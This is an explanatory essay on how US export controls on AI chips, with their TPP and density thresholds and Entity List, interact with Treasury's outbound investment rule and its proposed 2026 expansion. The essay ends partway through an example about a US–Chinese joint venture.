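# US outbound investment rules and export controls on AI chips: how the two fit together

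## What the chip export controls covered and what they left open

The United States uses two sets of rules to slow China's progress in advanced computer chips and artificial intelligence. Export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), limit sales to China of the chips, the machines that make them, and the technical knowledge behind both. Investment rules, run by the Treasury Department and in effect since 2 January 2025, ban or track certain American stakes in Chinese firms that build such technology themselves. The export controls on advanced chips came first, in October 2022, and the investment rules are best understood as an attempt to deal with American funding of these firms, which the controls could not reach.

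### How export licensing works

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under these rules, a sale may need a licence because of what the item is, where it is going, who the buyer is, or what the buyer will do with it.

The Commerce Control List sets controls by item and destination. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a technical description, and the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. Under end-use rules, an item that could otherwise go to China without a licence needs one if the exporter knows it will serve a listed purpose. The Entity List names foreign organisations whose purchases need scrutiny, whatever the item. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury adds names to it by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

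BIS reviews most licence applications for advanced chips bound for China under a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement often differs little from a ban in practice. The EAR can also cover many goods made abroad, even if they never enter the United States, when the foreign factory uses certain American technology, software or equipment.

### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new list entry for advanced AI chips, ECCN 3A090. It covered only chips that met two conditions. A chip's computing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to reach 4,800. The chip also had to exchange data with chips other than ordinary memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made sense because developers train large AI models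 on many chips at once, which must constantly pass results to each other.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training, met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (312 × 16 = 4,992), and its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 for Chinese customers. The A800 kept the 4,992 figure but had an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second, so it fell outside the entry.

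Chips were only part of the rule. BIS also listed a set of chipmaking tools, mostly machines that deposit very thin layers of metals such as cobalt and tungsten. It required a licence for certain chips and computers going into a Chinese supercomputer, which it defined as a system of at least 100 petaflops at double precision within 41,600 cubic feet. And it required one for any item under the EAR that the exporter knew would help to make chips at an advanced Chinese fabrication plant, or "fab". A fab counted as advanced if it made any of these:

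- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below;
- NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM memory at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less.

BIS extended the licence requirement for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, to cover more foreign-made goods. It expected the whole package to add about 1,700 licence applications a year, nearly all for chips and computers.

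### Why BIS changed the test in 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the chip entry. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it explained that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The agency named no product, but the A800 fits the description.

The new test dropped the interconnect condition, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* notes. (One of BIS's replies to commenters states that the condition survives, but the printed entry contains no such limit.) In its place came two measures. Total processing performance, or TPP, is the old measure of computing power with a tidier definition:

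TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. An A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-add steps per second, which gives the usual figure of 312 trillion operations per second and the same TPP of 4,992. The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with non-planar transistors.

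Without the density threshold, buyers could get around the TPP limit of 4,800 by ordering more, smaller chips. If an A100 were cut in half, each half would have a TPP of only 2,496. But its area would also halve, to about 413 square millimetres, so its density would stay at roughly 6.0. The 2023 entry would still cover each half, because it applies to any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

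Part "a" of the revised ECCN 3A090 covers these dense chips and every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Part "b" covers weaker chips with a density below 5.92. These have either a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. For data-centre chips in part "b", the seller could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are outside the entry unless their TPP is 4,800 or more.

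Nvidia again designed a chip to fit within the limits. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit. It also had to stay below the density limit of 3.2, which applies to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. At the H20's TPP, that requires a die larger than 740 square millimetres. Its die is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.9.

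| Chip | Computing power | Interconnect | October 2022 entry | October 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Inside: meets both conditions | Inside: TPP above 4,800 |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Outside: interconnect too slow | Inside: TPP above 4,800 |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Outside: power below 4,800 | Outside: TPP below 2,400, density below 3.2 |

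The H20's interconnect is faster than the A100's. Once BIS stopped counting that feature, Nvidia had no reason to weaken it.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and to buyers anywhere with a Chinese parent company, because BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. BIS only asked for comments on renting computing power from cloud providers, including on rules that would make providers check who their customers are.

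### What an American investor could still do

All of these restrictions apply to an item, to technical knowledge about an item, or to work done on one. If a Californian venture fund bought a fifth of a Shanghai chip designer, took a seat on its board and found it a chief engineer, the fund would have exported nothing. It would have no reason to apply to BIS, even if the company was designing a direct rival to the A100. The controls would affect the designer later, when it looked for a foreign factory to make its chips or a Chinese factory that could buy the tools to make them. A company that trains AI models might never be affected if it already had enough computing power.

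The export controls came closest to limiting investors with the 2022 restriction on "US persons", a term that includes American citizens and permanent residents living abroad. BIS required a licence for nine activities, all of which involve shipping, facilitating a shipment, or servicing. Each involves an item that the EAR does not ordinarily cover, such as a machine made entirely abroad. Each also involves chipmaking in China, either at an advanced fab, at a fab whose level the American cannot determine, or with the newly listed tools. An American engineer therefore needed a licence to keep maintaining a foreign machine in an advanced Chinese fab. The list does not include owning shares in the fab or advising its managers on strategy.

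The limits of the restriction were less clear. It rests on an older ban on "support" for weapons programmes, and BIS described support as "including, but not limited to" those same three kinds of activity. In 2023 BIS told one commenter that facilitating covers more than authorising a shipment. When another asked about someone who only processes payments for products, the agency pointed to a new exclusion for certain administrative and clerical work, which helps bookkeepers more than people who arrange deals. An investor who personally arranged the purchase of a machine for an advanced fab would have been wise to ask for a licence. An investor who gave technical advice would have been wise to do the same, because sending someone controlled technology for developing a listed chip is itself an export. Ordinary equity finance and business advice were not restricted.

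BIS seems to have thought that its controls did not already cover venture capital and private equity funds. One commenter complained that Americans in these industries were helping Chinese companies obtain chip talent, intellectual property and equipment from around the world. BIS replied that it shared the concern about evasion and listed its existing controls, but for investment it pointed to Executive Order 14105, a programme run by another department.

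### The argument of Executive Order 14105

President Biden made the case for a separate investment regime in *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the order he signed on 9 August 2023.

Biden argues that some countries, which he calls "countries of concern", run long-term programmes to advance technologies that matter to their armed forces, intelligence services, surveillance and cyber operations. The annex to his order names only China, together with Hong Kong and Macau. He says countries of concern remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, so commercial advances can also serve the military. He considers progress in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI especially dangerous because it speeds up work on advanced weapons and codebreaking.

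The order then turns to American investment. Biden wrote that countries of concern exploit, or could exploit, certain American investments. Besides money, he wrote, investors bring standing and prominence, help with management, networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and easier access to further finance. He added that open investment is generally good for the United States, but that some of it may speed up the development of sensitive technology. He concluded that China's progress is an "unusual and extraordinary threat", the legal standard for using a president's emergency economic powers, and that some American investment risks making the threat worse. He told Treasury to ban the most dangerous kinds of deal and require notice of others.

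The first three steps had already been used to justify the chip controls, and anyone who accepts those controls has little reason to reject them here. The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, which is worded cautiously. Exploitation may be happening or may only be possible, and investments "may accelerate" Chinese progress. Biden did not cite a case in which American money had done so or quantify the help. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, repeated the claim more firmly, stating that American investments "are often more valuable than their capital alone", but it did not measure the difference either.

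### How much American money was involved

*Turn Off the Tap*, a February 2023 paper by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has the most careful count from before the order. They searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, for investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021 and found 2,299 transactions. A total of 167 American investors took part in 401 of them, or 17 percent.

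The American presence looks larger by value. Those 401 transactions raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, which is 37 percent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised. However, the $40.2 billion is the total for every funding round that included at least one American investor. Americans contributed less than that, perhaps much less, but the database does not show how much of each round came from them.

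*A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 760 deals in a period running into 2023, totaling $40.29 billion and involving 243 American investors and 474 Chinese AI companies. It presents the whole sum as American funding. The Georgetown count reached almost the same total with roughly half as many deals, so the two must differ in method somewhere, and the $40.29 billion is better treated as an upper bound. CNAS also counted 58 deals involving American firms in China's semiconductor industry between 2017 and 2020.

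After the order, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) published more detail on individual investors, from its investigation of five American venture capital firms. On AI, Fox Business' *US VC firms investing billions in Chinese AI, military and tech firms* reports that four of the firms had put over $130 million into companies that the US government had blacklisted over human rights abuses, and that all five together had put about $154 million into companies supporting the Chinese military or its contractors. On chips, Mondaq's *House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Releases Findings* lists more than $1 billion invested in more than 150 semiconductor companies. That includes over $50 million for SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and over $35 million for a chip company that the US government had already blacklisted for supporting the military.

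These sums are small compared with the $110 billion, but the last one shows that blacklisting a company did not keep American capital out. Weinstein and Luong had noticed the same gap a year earlier and recommended a mechanism to stop Americans from investing in companies on the Entity List.

### Does China need the money?

One objection is that China has plenty of capital of its own, and the Georgetown data support this. Of the roughly 1,900 transactions without an American participant, 92 percent involved only Chinese investors. Those deals make up about three quarters of the whole sample. The state has since added much more money. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes new national AI funds, a preference for early-stage companies and commitments of hundreds of billions of yuan, so much that money keeps flowing to firms with no clear path to profit. If an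 American fund left a funding round there, another investor would probably take its place.

This argument seems right about money. Defenders of the investment rules mostly concede it and point instead to the rest of Biden's list. They argue that a state fund can replace the dollars but cannot easily replace a famous Silicon Valley investor's contacts, coaching and name. Some evidence supports them. In the Georgetown sample, 91 percent of the American deals came at venture capital stages, when a company is young and such help should matter most. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that American venture firms had given Chinese companies expertise, helped them find and hire talent, and lent them credibility with co-investors and industry partners.

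Deal sizes point the same way, though weakly. On the Georgetown totals, rounds with an American investor averaged about $100 million, and rounds without one averaged about $37 million. The Americans' involvement may have attracted other investors, or the Americans may have chosen companies that were already heading for large rounds. The totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The objection weakens some items on Biden's list more than others. Easier access to further finance is worth little to a company that the state is already eager to fund. Management experience, foreign talent and access to foreign markets are harder to find at home, so the reply to the objection depends on them, but nobody has measured what they are worth. Weinstein and Luong acknowledged that financial data alone show little about how common such help is or how much it matters, as Fox Business reports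 in *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms*. They still thought that cutting it off might turn out to be a key part of a well-designed regime. They advised starting with a pilot programme to collect data, because the government was in no position to monitor the investment it was thinking of restricting.

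## Which technologies and companies each regime covers

Treasury's investment regulation, known as the outbound rule, applies to American investment in a "covered foreign person", which is a company that has a tie to China, Hong Kong or Macau and works on one of the activities Treasury lists. Treasury bans investment in companies doing the most sensitive of these activities (a "prohibited transaction") and requires a report on investment in the others (a "notifiable transaction").

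### Banned and notifiable activities

The law firm WilmerHale hosts a copy of the final regulation that shows the changes from Treasury's 2024 draft. The regulation sorts work on chips and AI as follows.

| The company's work | Treasury bans investment if it involves | Treasury requires a report if it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Designing chips | Chips at or above the limits in ECCN 3A090.a; chips designed to run at 4.5 kelvin or below | Any other chip |
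| Fabricating chips | Logic chips with non-planar transistors or at 16/14 nanometres or less; NAND memory with 128 layers or more; DRAM memory at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less; chips made from gallium compounds, graphene transistors or carbon nanotubes; chips designed to run at 4.5 kelvin or below | Any other chip |
| Packaging chips | Advanced packaging, such as stacking dies on top of each other | Any other packaging |
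| Making chip tools and software | Chip-design software; machines for processing wafers in volume; machines for advanced packaging in volume; items designed only for extreme ultraviolet lithography | (no such tier) |
| Building or selling supercomputers | Systems of at least 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet | (no such tier) |
| Developing AI systems | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences; systems designed only for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | More than 10²³ operations in training; systems designed for those same uses among others; systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots |

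The reporting tier has no minimum performance threshold for chips. A Chinese company that designs a simple controller chip for washing machines is a covered foreign person, although the export controls on chips mostly do not apply to such a company.

Treasury's ban on investing in toolmakers is also broader than the corresponding BIS control. In 2022 BIS listed only particular machines, whereas Treasury's ban covers the maker of any machine designed to process wafers in volume, including machines for old generations of chip. This makes some sense, because a Chinese toolmaker that serves older fabs today may later make replacements for the American machines that BIS keeps out of newer fabs.

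### What Treasury borrowed from BIS

Many of the limits in the "ban" column come from BIS. Treasury's threshold for chip design is part "a" of the BIS entry for advanced AI chips. Treasury took its supercomputer definition and its limits for logic, NAND and DRAM from BIS's October 2022 rule, which used those limits to define an advanced fab. BIS uses the fab limits to decide which Chinese factories Americans may supply, while Treasury uses them to decide which factories Americans may invest in.

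Treasury also uses BIS's lists of companies. A deal that would otherwise only need to be reported is banned if the Chinese company is on the Entity List or BIS's Military End User List, or if it meets BIS's definition of a military-intelligence end user. Treasury's own sanctions lists and the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations have the same effect.

Under the outbound rule, a company's blacklisting matters only if the company also does work described in the table above. The rule does not stop an American from buying a stake in a blacklisted shipbuilder that does no work in chips, AI or quantum technology. It therefore adopts only part of Weinstein and Luong's recommendation to stop investment in companies on the Entity List.

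Some of these borrowings change when BIS changes its rules. Treasury's text refers to ECCN 3A090.a by its place in the export regulations and gives no figures or date, so the natural reading is that the investment ban follows the entry as BIS amends it. Similarly, when BIS adds a chip designer to the Entity List, new investment in that designer becomes illegal without any action by Treasury. But Treasury wrote the numbers for the fab limits and the supercomputer definition into its own regulation, so those stay the same until Treasury amends them, even if BIS changes its own definitions.

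The outbound rule uses the current version of the export-control entry for chips, so a change to that entry can also change which investments are banned. If the rule had existed in 2023, when BIS rewrote the entry and dropped its interconnect condition, US investment in a Chinese company designing a chip like the A800 would have gone immediately from reportable to banned.

If BIS instead raised the limits in 3A090.a so that American companies could sell better chips in China, Americans could also invest in Chinese companies designing chips of the same power, subject only to a report. A common argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps Chinese buyers dependent on American suppliers, but financing Chinese rivals makes those buyers less dependent. BIS could avoid this problem by leaving 3A090.a unchanged and approving more export licences, since Treasury's line between banned and reportable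 investments depends only on that entry.

### One chip designer under three sets of facts

Suppose an American fund wants to buy a fifth of a Shanghai company that designs chips and does no other work on Treasury's list. The company's chip matches Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9. Part "a" of the entry covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The chip meets neither test, so the fund may invest but must report the deal.

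If the company fitted the same computing power onto a smaller die of 400 square millimetres, the density would be 2,368 ÷ 400 = 5.92, and Treasury would ban the deal.

If the company designs a chip with the A100's TPP of 4,992, the fund may not invest, whatever the size of the die, because the TPP is above 4,800.

Finally, suppose the company never went beyond its 2,368 chip, but BIS has put it on the Entity List. The fund may not invest, even though the chip is still below the threshold, because the company is listed and engages in a notifiable activity.

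Treasury borrowed only part "a" of the entry, so the two regimes treat mid-range chips differently. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 4, for example, falls under part "b". An American has to go to BIS before selling one to China, but can invest in a Chinese company designing one as long as they report the investment to Treasury.

BIS can also be stricter than Treasury about the weaker chip. Chip factories outside China must presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut this presumption. The Shanghai company might therefore struggle to get its 2,368 chip made abroad. The presumption should not affect the fund, though, because Treasury's text refers to the entry's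 performance limits, which the presumption does not change.

### AI developers and AI models

When Treasury wrote the outbound rule, BIS had no entry for AI models that Treasury could use. Treasury chose training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a system, as one of its tests. The 2024 draft listed 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations as possible thresholds for a report, and 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ for a ban. Treasury chose 10²³ for reports and 10²⁵ for the ban.

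An A100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A thousand of them would reach 10²³ operations in about nine days, and ten thousand would reach 10²⁵ in about three months. Treasury counts every operation equally, whereas TPP gives more weight to operations on numbers with more bits.

The end-use tests apply regardless of how much compute a company uses, and they depend heavily on the company's intent. For example, a company might develop face-recognition software that works equally well for shops and for a state surveillance network. Treasury bans the investment if the company intends the software to be used for surveillance, but requires only a report if surveillance is just one of the uses it was designed for and the company does not intend that use. An investor may find it hard to tell these cases apart.

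Some AI companies fall outside the rule altogether, such as the developer of a customer-service chatbot that took less than 10²³ operations to train and has none of the listed uses. The rule also doesn't cover a company whose product runs on someone else's model, unless the company substantively modifies that model or designs its own.

The chip controls affect AI developers only indirectly, by limiting the computing power they can buy. BIS tried once to control AI models themselves, in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, and it also created ECCN 4E091 for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers had kept the weights private. That is ten times Treasury's threshold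 for banning an investment and a thousand times its threshold for requiring a report. BIS wanted to control where finished models went, while Treasury was concerned with the companies training them.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the control on model weights, but that month the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS told officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The control remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The same rule that removed it also introduced new restrictions on chips in data centres serving Chinese-headquartered companies (the remote-access rule). Of the two regimes, only Treasury's now has a threshold for AI models.

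### Which companies count as Chinese

Under the outbound rule, a company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated or headquartered in China or has its principal place of business there. A company based elsewhere also counts if the Chinese government controls it, or if Chinese citizens, companies or state bodies together hold at least 50 percent of its equity, voting shares or board votes.

Treasury applies the 50 percent test again one level down. If Chinese citizens own half of a Singaporean company, and that company owns half of a Dutch chip designer, the Dutch designer counts as Chinese even though the citizens' combined economic share in it is only 25 percent.

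A company also counts as a covered foreign person if it has a board seat, a stake or contractual control in one or more Chinese companies doing listed work, and more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses comes from or runs through them. Treasury adds these companies' contributions together, leaving out any below $50,000 a year.

Suppose a Cayman Islands holding company with European owners earns 30 percent of its revenue from a Shanghai chip designer and 25 percent from a Shenzhen fab, and holds a large stake in both. Together they account for 55 percent of its revenue, so the outbound rule applies to investment in the holding company too. Without this test, Americans could invest in a Chinese chip business by buying shares in its foreign parent.

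BIS has no single ownership test comparable to these. The Entity List has traditionally applied only to the organisations named on it, so a separately incorporated subsidiary could still buy goods that its listed parent could not. BIS tried to end this with its affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025, which extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. On 10 November 2025, it suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027.

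The outbound rule has a similar gap. It bans an otherwise notifiable deal if the company is "included on" the Entity List. For Treasury's main sanctions list, the text also covers companies in which listed persons own half or more, but it doesn't do the same for the Entity List. An American may therefore invest in an unlisted subsidiary of a listed chip designer and only report the deal, provided the subsidiary's own work is only notifiable. Reviving the affiliates rule might not change this, because that rule extends the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates without adding them to the list.

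For the remote-access rule, BIS checks whether a data centre's customer, or the customer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China or another listed country. Treasury's test can give a different result. If several Chinese citizens each own a small part of a company based in Singapore, and together own more than half of it, Treasury treats the company as Chinese, but BIS may find no Chinese parent company.

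### The COINS Act and the 2026 proposal

The outbound rule relies on emergency powers, so a president could end it by revoking the underlying order. In December 2025 Congress gave the programme its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, as part of the annual defence bill. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) notes that the act largely keeps the existing bans and reporting duties, adds countries and technologies, and takes effect only through new Treasury regulations.

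Treasury published its draft of those regulations on 22 October 2026. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the final rule is due by 13 March 2027. The current rule stays in force until then, and the new one would not apply to past deals, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The proposal adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern. It also names Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, although Stan (2026) reports in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* that Treasury does not think Venezuela meets the definition today. The proposal also adds hypersonic systems to the covered technologies because the act requires it, and biotechnology because Treasury used its power to add sectors.

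Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* describes the other changes in detail. For chips, the ban would extend to high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory used beside AI chips), radiation-hardened chips, and inputs for deep ultraviolet lithography, an older way of printing circuits than extreme ultraviolet lithography. It would also cover optical parts for AI data centres. Work on the interconnects that link processors in large computers would require a report.

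Treasury's proposal would also make the definition of a Chinese company much wider. It would cover any company under the "control or direction" of a Chinese person, whether through shares, a contract or some other means. The current rule has a similar test, but only for control by the Chinese government. The proposal would extend it to control by Chinese companies and private citizens, so a Singaporean start-up could be covered if its Chinese founder runs it and owns 20 percent of its shares. A company's principal place of business could also be wherever it does most of its work, even if its managers are elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury had in mind companies such as Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore.

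The Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it considers part of China's military effort would join the lists that turn a notifiable deal into a banned one. A deal would also be banned if one of the target company's affiliates or subsidiaries were listed. This would close a gap for investors that remains open for exporters while BIS's affiliates rule is suspended.

### A ban on AI investment without thresholds

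The largest change for AI would be the removal of the thresholds, so that training compute and end use no longer matter. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that Treasury would replace the current tiers with a ban on investing in covered companies that develop any AI system. The draft calls AI systems "super intelligence systems", following a September 2026 executive order that renamed AI.

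Rhodium Group reports that Treasury dropped the compute thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. Fixed thresholds do become less reliable over time, because better training methods let developers build capable models below them and cheaper computing pushes more ordinary models above them. The current rule requires Treasury to reassess its thresholds periodically, but any new threshold would start going out of date immediately. A flat ban also means investors don't have to find out how much compute a Chinese company used, which outsiders can rarely check.

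But the ban would also cover many companies of no military interest. The current definition of an AI system already covers almost any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions from data, and any product that runs on one. The compute and end-use tests have kept most such companies out of the rule. Without them, the developer of a small model that predicts when lifts need repair would face the same ban as a leading Chinese AI laboratory. Rhodium Group expects the new definition to include agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. How many companies the ban covers will depend heavily on whether the final rule keeps the current allowance for companies that only build on other people's models.

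Investors would have to check more because so many companies now use AI somewhere in their products. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, as saying that the proposal "will require more substantial compliance programs".

Treasury would also stop receiving reports of AI deals below the level of a ban, which identify American investors and the Chinese developers they invest in. Keeping 10²³ operations as a floor would have spared the lift-repair company without requiring Treasury to say where the frontier of AI lies. The floor would also have to be raised over time, but setting it slightly too low would do much less harm than having none.

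## Which dealings each regime stops

Export controls apply to an item wherever it goes. If an American distributor sells an advanced Nvidia chip to a company in Dubai, that company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to resell the chip to Shanghai, even if no American takes part in the resale. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the agency's power over goods made abroad with American technology to more chipmaking equipment.

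The outbound rule depends instead on who is investing. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) restricts "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law (with their foreign branches), and anyone physically in the United States. A foreign fund manager is therefore a US person while on a business trip to New York.

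American investors also have duties for the foreign entities they control. An investor controls a foreign company if it holds more than half of the company's votes or its board's votes, and a foreign fund if it is the fund's general partner or investment adviser. The investor must take "all reasonable steps" to stop such an entity from making a banned investment, and must report any notifiable investment the entity makes.

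Export controls can apply to a deal that involves no Americans, but the outbound investment rules do not. For example, a Singaporean toolmaker may need a BIS licence to sell an advanced Chinese fab a machine that contains American technology, while a Singaporean pension fund can buy a fifth of the same fab without US approval.

### Licences and self-assessment

An exporter must work out for itself whether a sale needs a licence and, if so, apply before shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve a chip's sale to one buyer and refuse it to another. BIS can also change how it judges applications without changing the list of controlled items. In January 2026, for example, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

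Treasury does not approve or refuse individual investments in this way. Investors must decide for themselves whether a deal is banned, notifiable or outside the rule, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). Treasury does not publish a list of covered companies. Investors have until 30 days after closing to report a notifiable deal, by which time the Chinese company may already have the money. The report covers the terms of the deal, the company's listed activities and its known customers. Treasury may ask questions, but the investor should expect only an acknowledgement of receipt.

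Because investors judge their own deals, their duties depend on what they know. Treasury counts three things as knowledge: actual knowledge, awareness that something is highly probable, and "reason to know". An investor who fails to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" may be responsible for whatever one would have revealed.

Suppose an American fund asks a Shanghai AI company how much computing power it used to train its model. If the company refuses to answer, that is a warning sign, and the fund can't safely invest on the assumption that the figure is low. If the company gives a plausible but false figure and guarantees it in the contract, the fund is in a much better position, but it is not fully protected, because Treasury does not treat contractual guarantees as a safe harbour.

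Treasury applies this test to what the investor knew when the deal closed. If the company moves into advanced chip design two years later, the investor has not broken the rule unless it knew, or had reason to know, that the move was coming. But an investor who later learns that the company was already doing listed work at closing must tell Treasury within 30 days, even if the rule would have banned the deal had the investor known.

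The outbound investment system is quicker than licensing and spares Treasury from reviewing every deal, but it gives investors less certainty. They have only their own records to show that they asked sensible questions, whereas an exporter with a licence has the government's permission for the sale.

The outbound rule's closest equivalent to an export licence is a national interest exemption, which an investor can ask Treasury to grant for a particular deal. Treasury considers matters such as critical supply chains, defence production and American technological leadership. It can attach conditions, and an exemption is valid only if it is in writing and signed by a senior Treasury official.

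### What counts as an investment

The outbound rule applies to six kinds of dealing:

- buying shares in a covered company, or an interest that can turn into shares, such as convertible debt;
- lending to a covered company on terms that give the lender a share of profits, the right to appoint directors, or similar powers;
- converting debt or another interest acquired since 2 January 2025 into shares;
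- buying, leasing or developing land, factories or other assets in China to start or expand listed work there;
- entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner, anywhere in the world, that will do listed work;
- taking a passive stake in a foreign fund that is likely to invest in Chinese chips, AI or quantum technology, if the fund then makes a covered investment.

Convertible debt can therefore require two reports, one when the investor acquires it and another when it becomes shares.

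The rule does not cover ordinary bank loans or bank transfers that pay for someone else's investment. A bank can also underwrite a Chinese company's share offering as long as it does not acquire shares itself.

Technology licences, consulting contracts and purchasing contracts are also outside the rule unless the parties use them to evade it. This exclusion is somewhat at odds with the argument for the rule, which relies heavily on the management help and contacts that investors bring. An American consultant can sell a Chinese chip designer advice on hiring and strategy, even if Treasury would ban the consultant from buying the company's shares. BIS would object only if the work involved something it controls, such as technology for developing a listed chip.

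Treasury also excepts several kinds of investment that would otherwise qualify. The most important exception is for publicly traded securities, along with funds registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, such as index funds. A passive investor in a private fund is exempt if the commitment is no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use the money for covered deals. Other exceptions protect:

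- derivatives that give no right to shares or to the company's assets;
- purchases of all the Chinese-held interests in a company, if it is no longer a covered company afterwards;
- an American parent's support for listed work that its foreign subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025;
- investments under binding commitments to funds that date from before the rule took effect;
- shares or share options that employees receive as pay.

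Wiseman and Tang report that the 2026 proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases.

### Buying listed shares in a Chinese chipmaker

The outbound rule lets an American buy shares in an advanced Chinese chipmaker on the Hong Kong stock exchange without reporting the purchase, even if the company is on the Entity List. This exception for publicly traded shares covers a stake of any size, but it stops applying if the investor gets rights, such as appointing a director, that go beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. The purchase needs no BIS licence either, because the investor exports nothing.

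A separate sanctions programme can still stop the purchase. Treasury keeps a list of companies in China's military-industrial complex, and Americans may not buy those companies' publicly traded shares.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury exempts passive holdings because it is concerned with the help and contacts that investors bring besides money. Someone who buys a few shares on an exchange offers neither, and usually pays another shareholder rather than the company. The exception also spares ordinary savers from having to check every company in an index fund.

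Critics, including members of the House Select Committee on the CCP, object that index funds still put American savings into blacklisted Chinese companies. Their objection is stronger if money alone can strengthen a military. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, whom Wiseman and Tang quote in support of the 2026 proposal, argues that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". Singleton was not discussing listed shares, but his argument is hard to reconcile with a broad exception for them.

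The critics' case is strongest when a listed company issues new shares, because the company then receives the money. McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* explains that Treasury's exception also covers these purchases if the new shares are of the same class as those already trading and interchangeable with them. An American can therefore help fund a listed chipmaker's next factory, but can't make the same investment in an unlisted rival. The exception is defensible only if China can easily replace the money, which is probably true for a large listed company.

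### Contributing technology to a joint venture

Suppose an American chip designer and a Chinese company form a joint venture in Shanghai to design AI chips. The American company contributes designs and know-how instead of cash.

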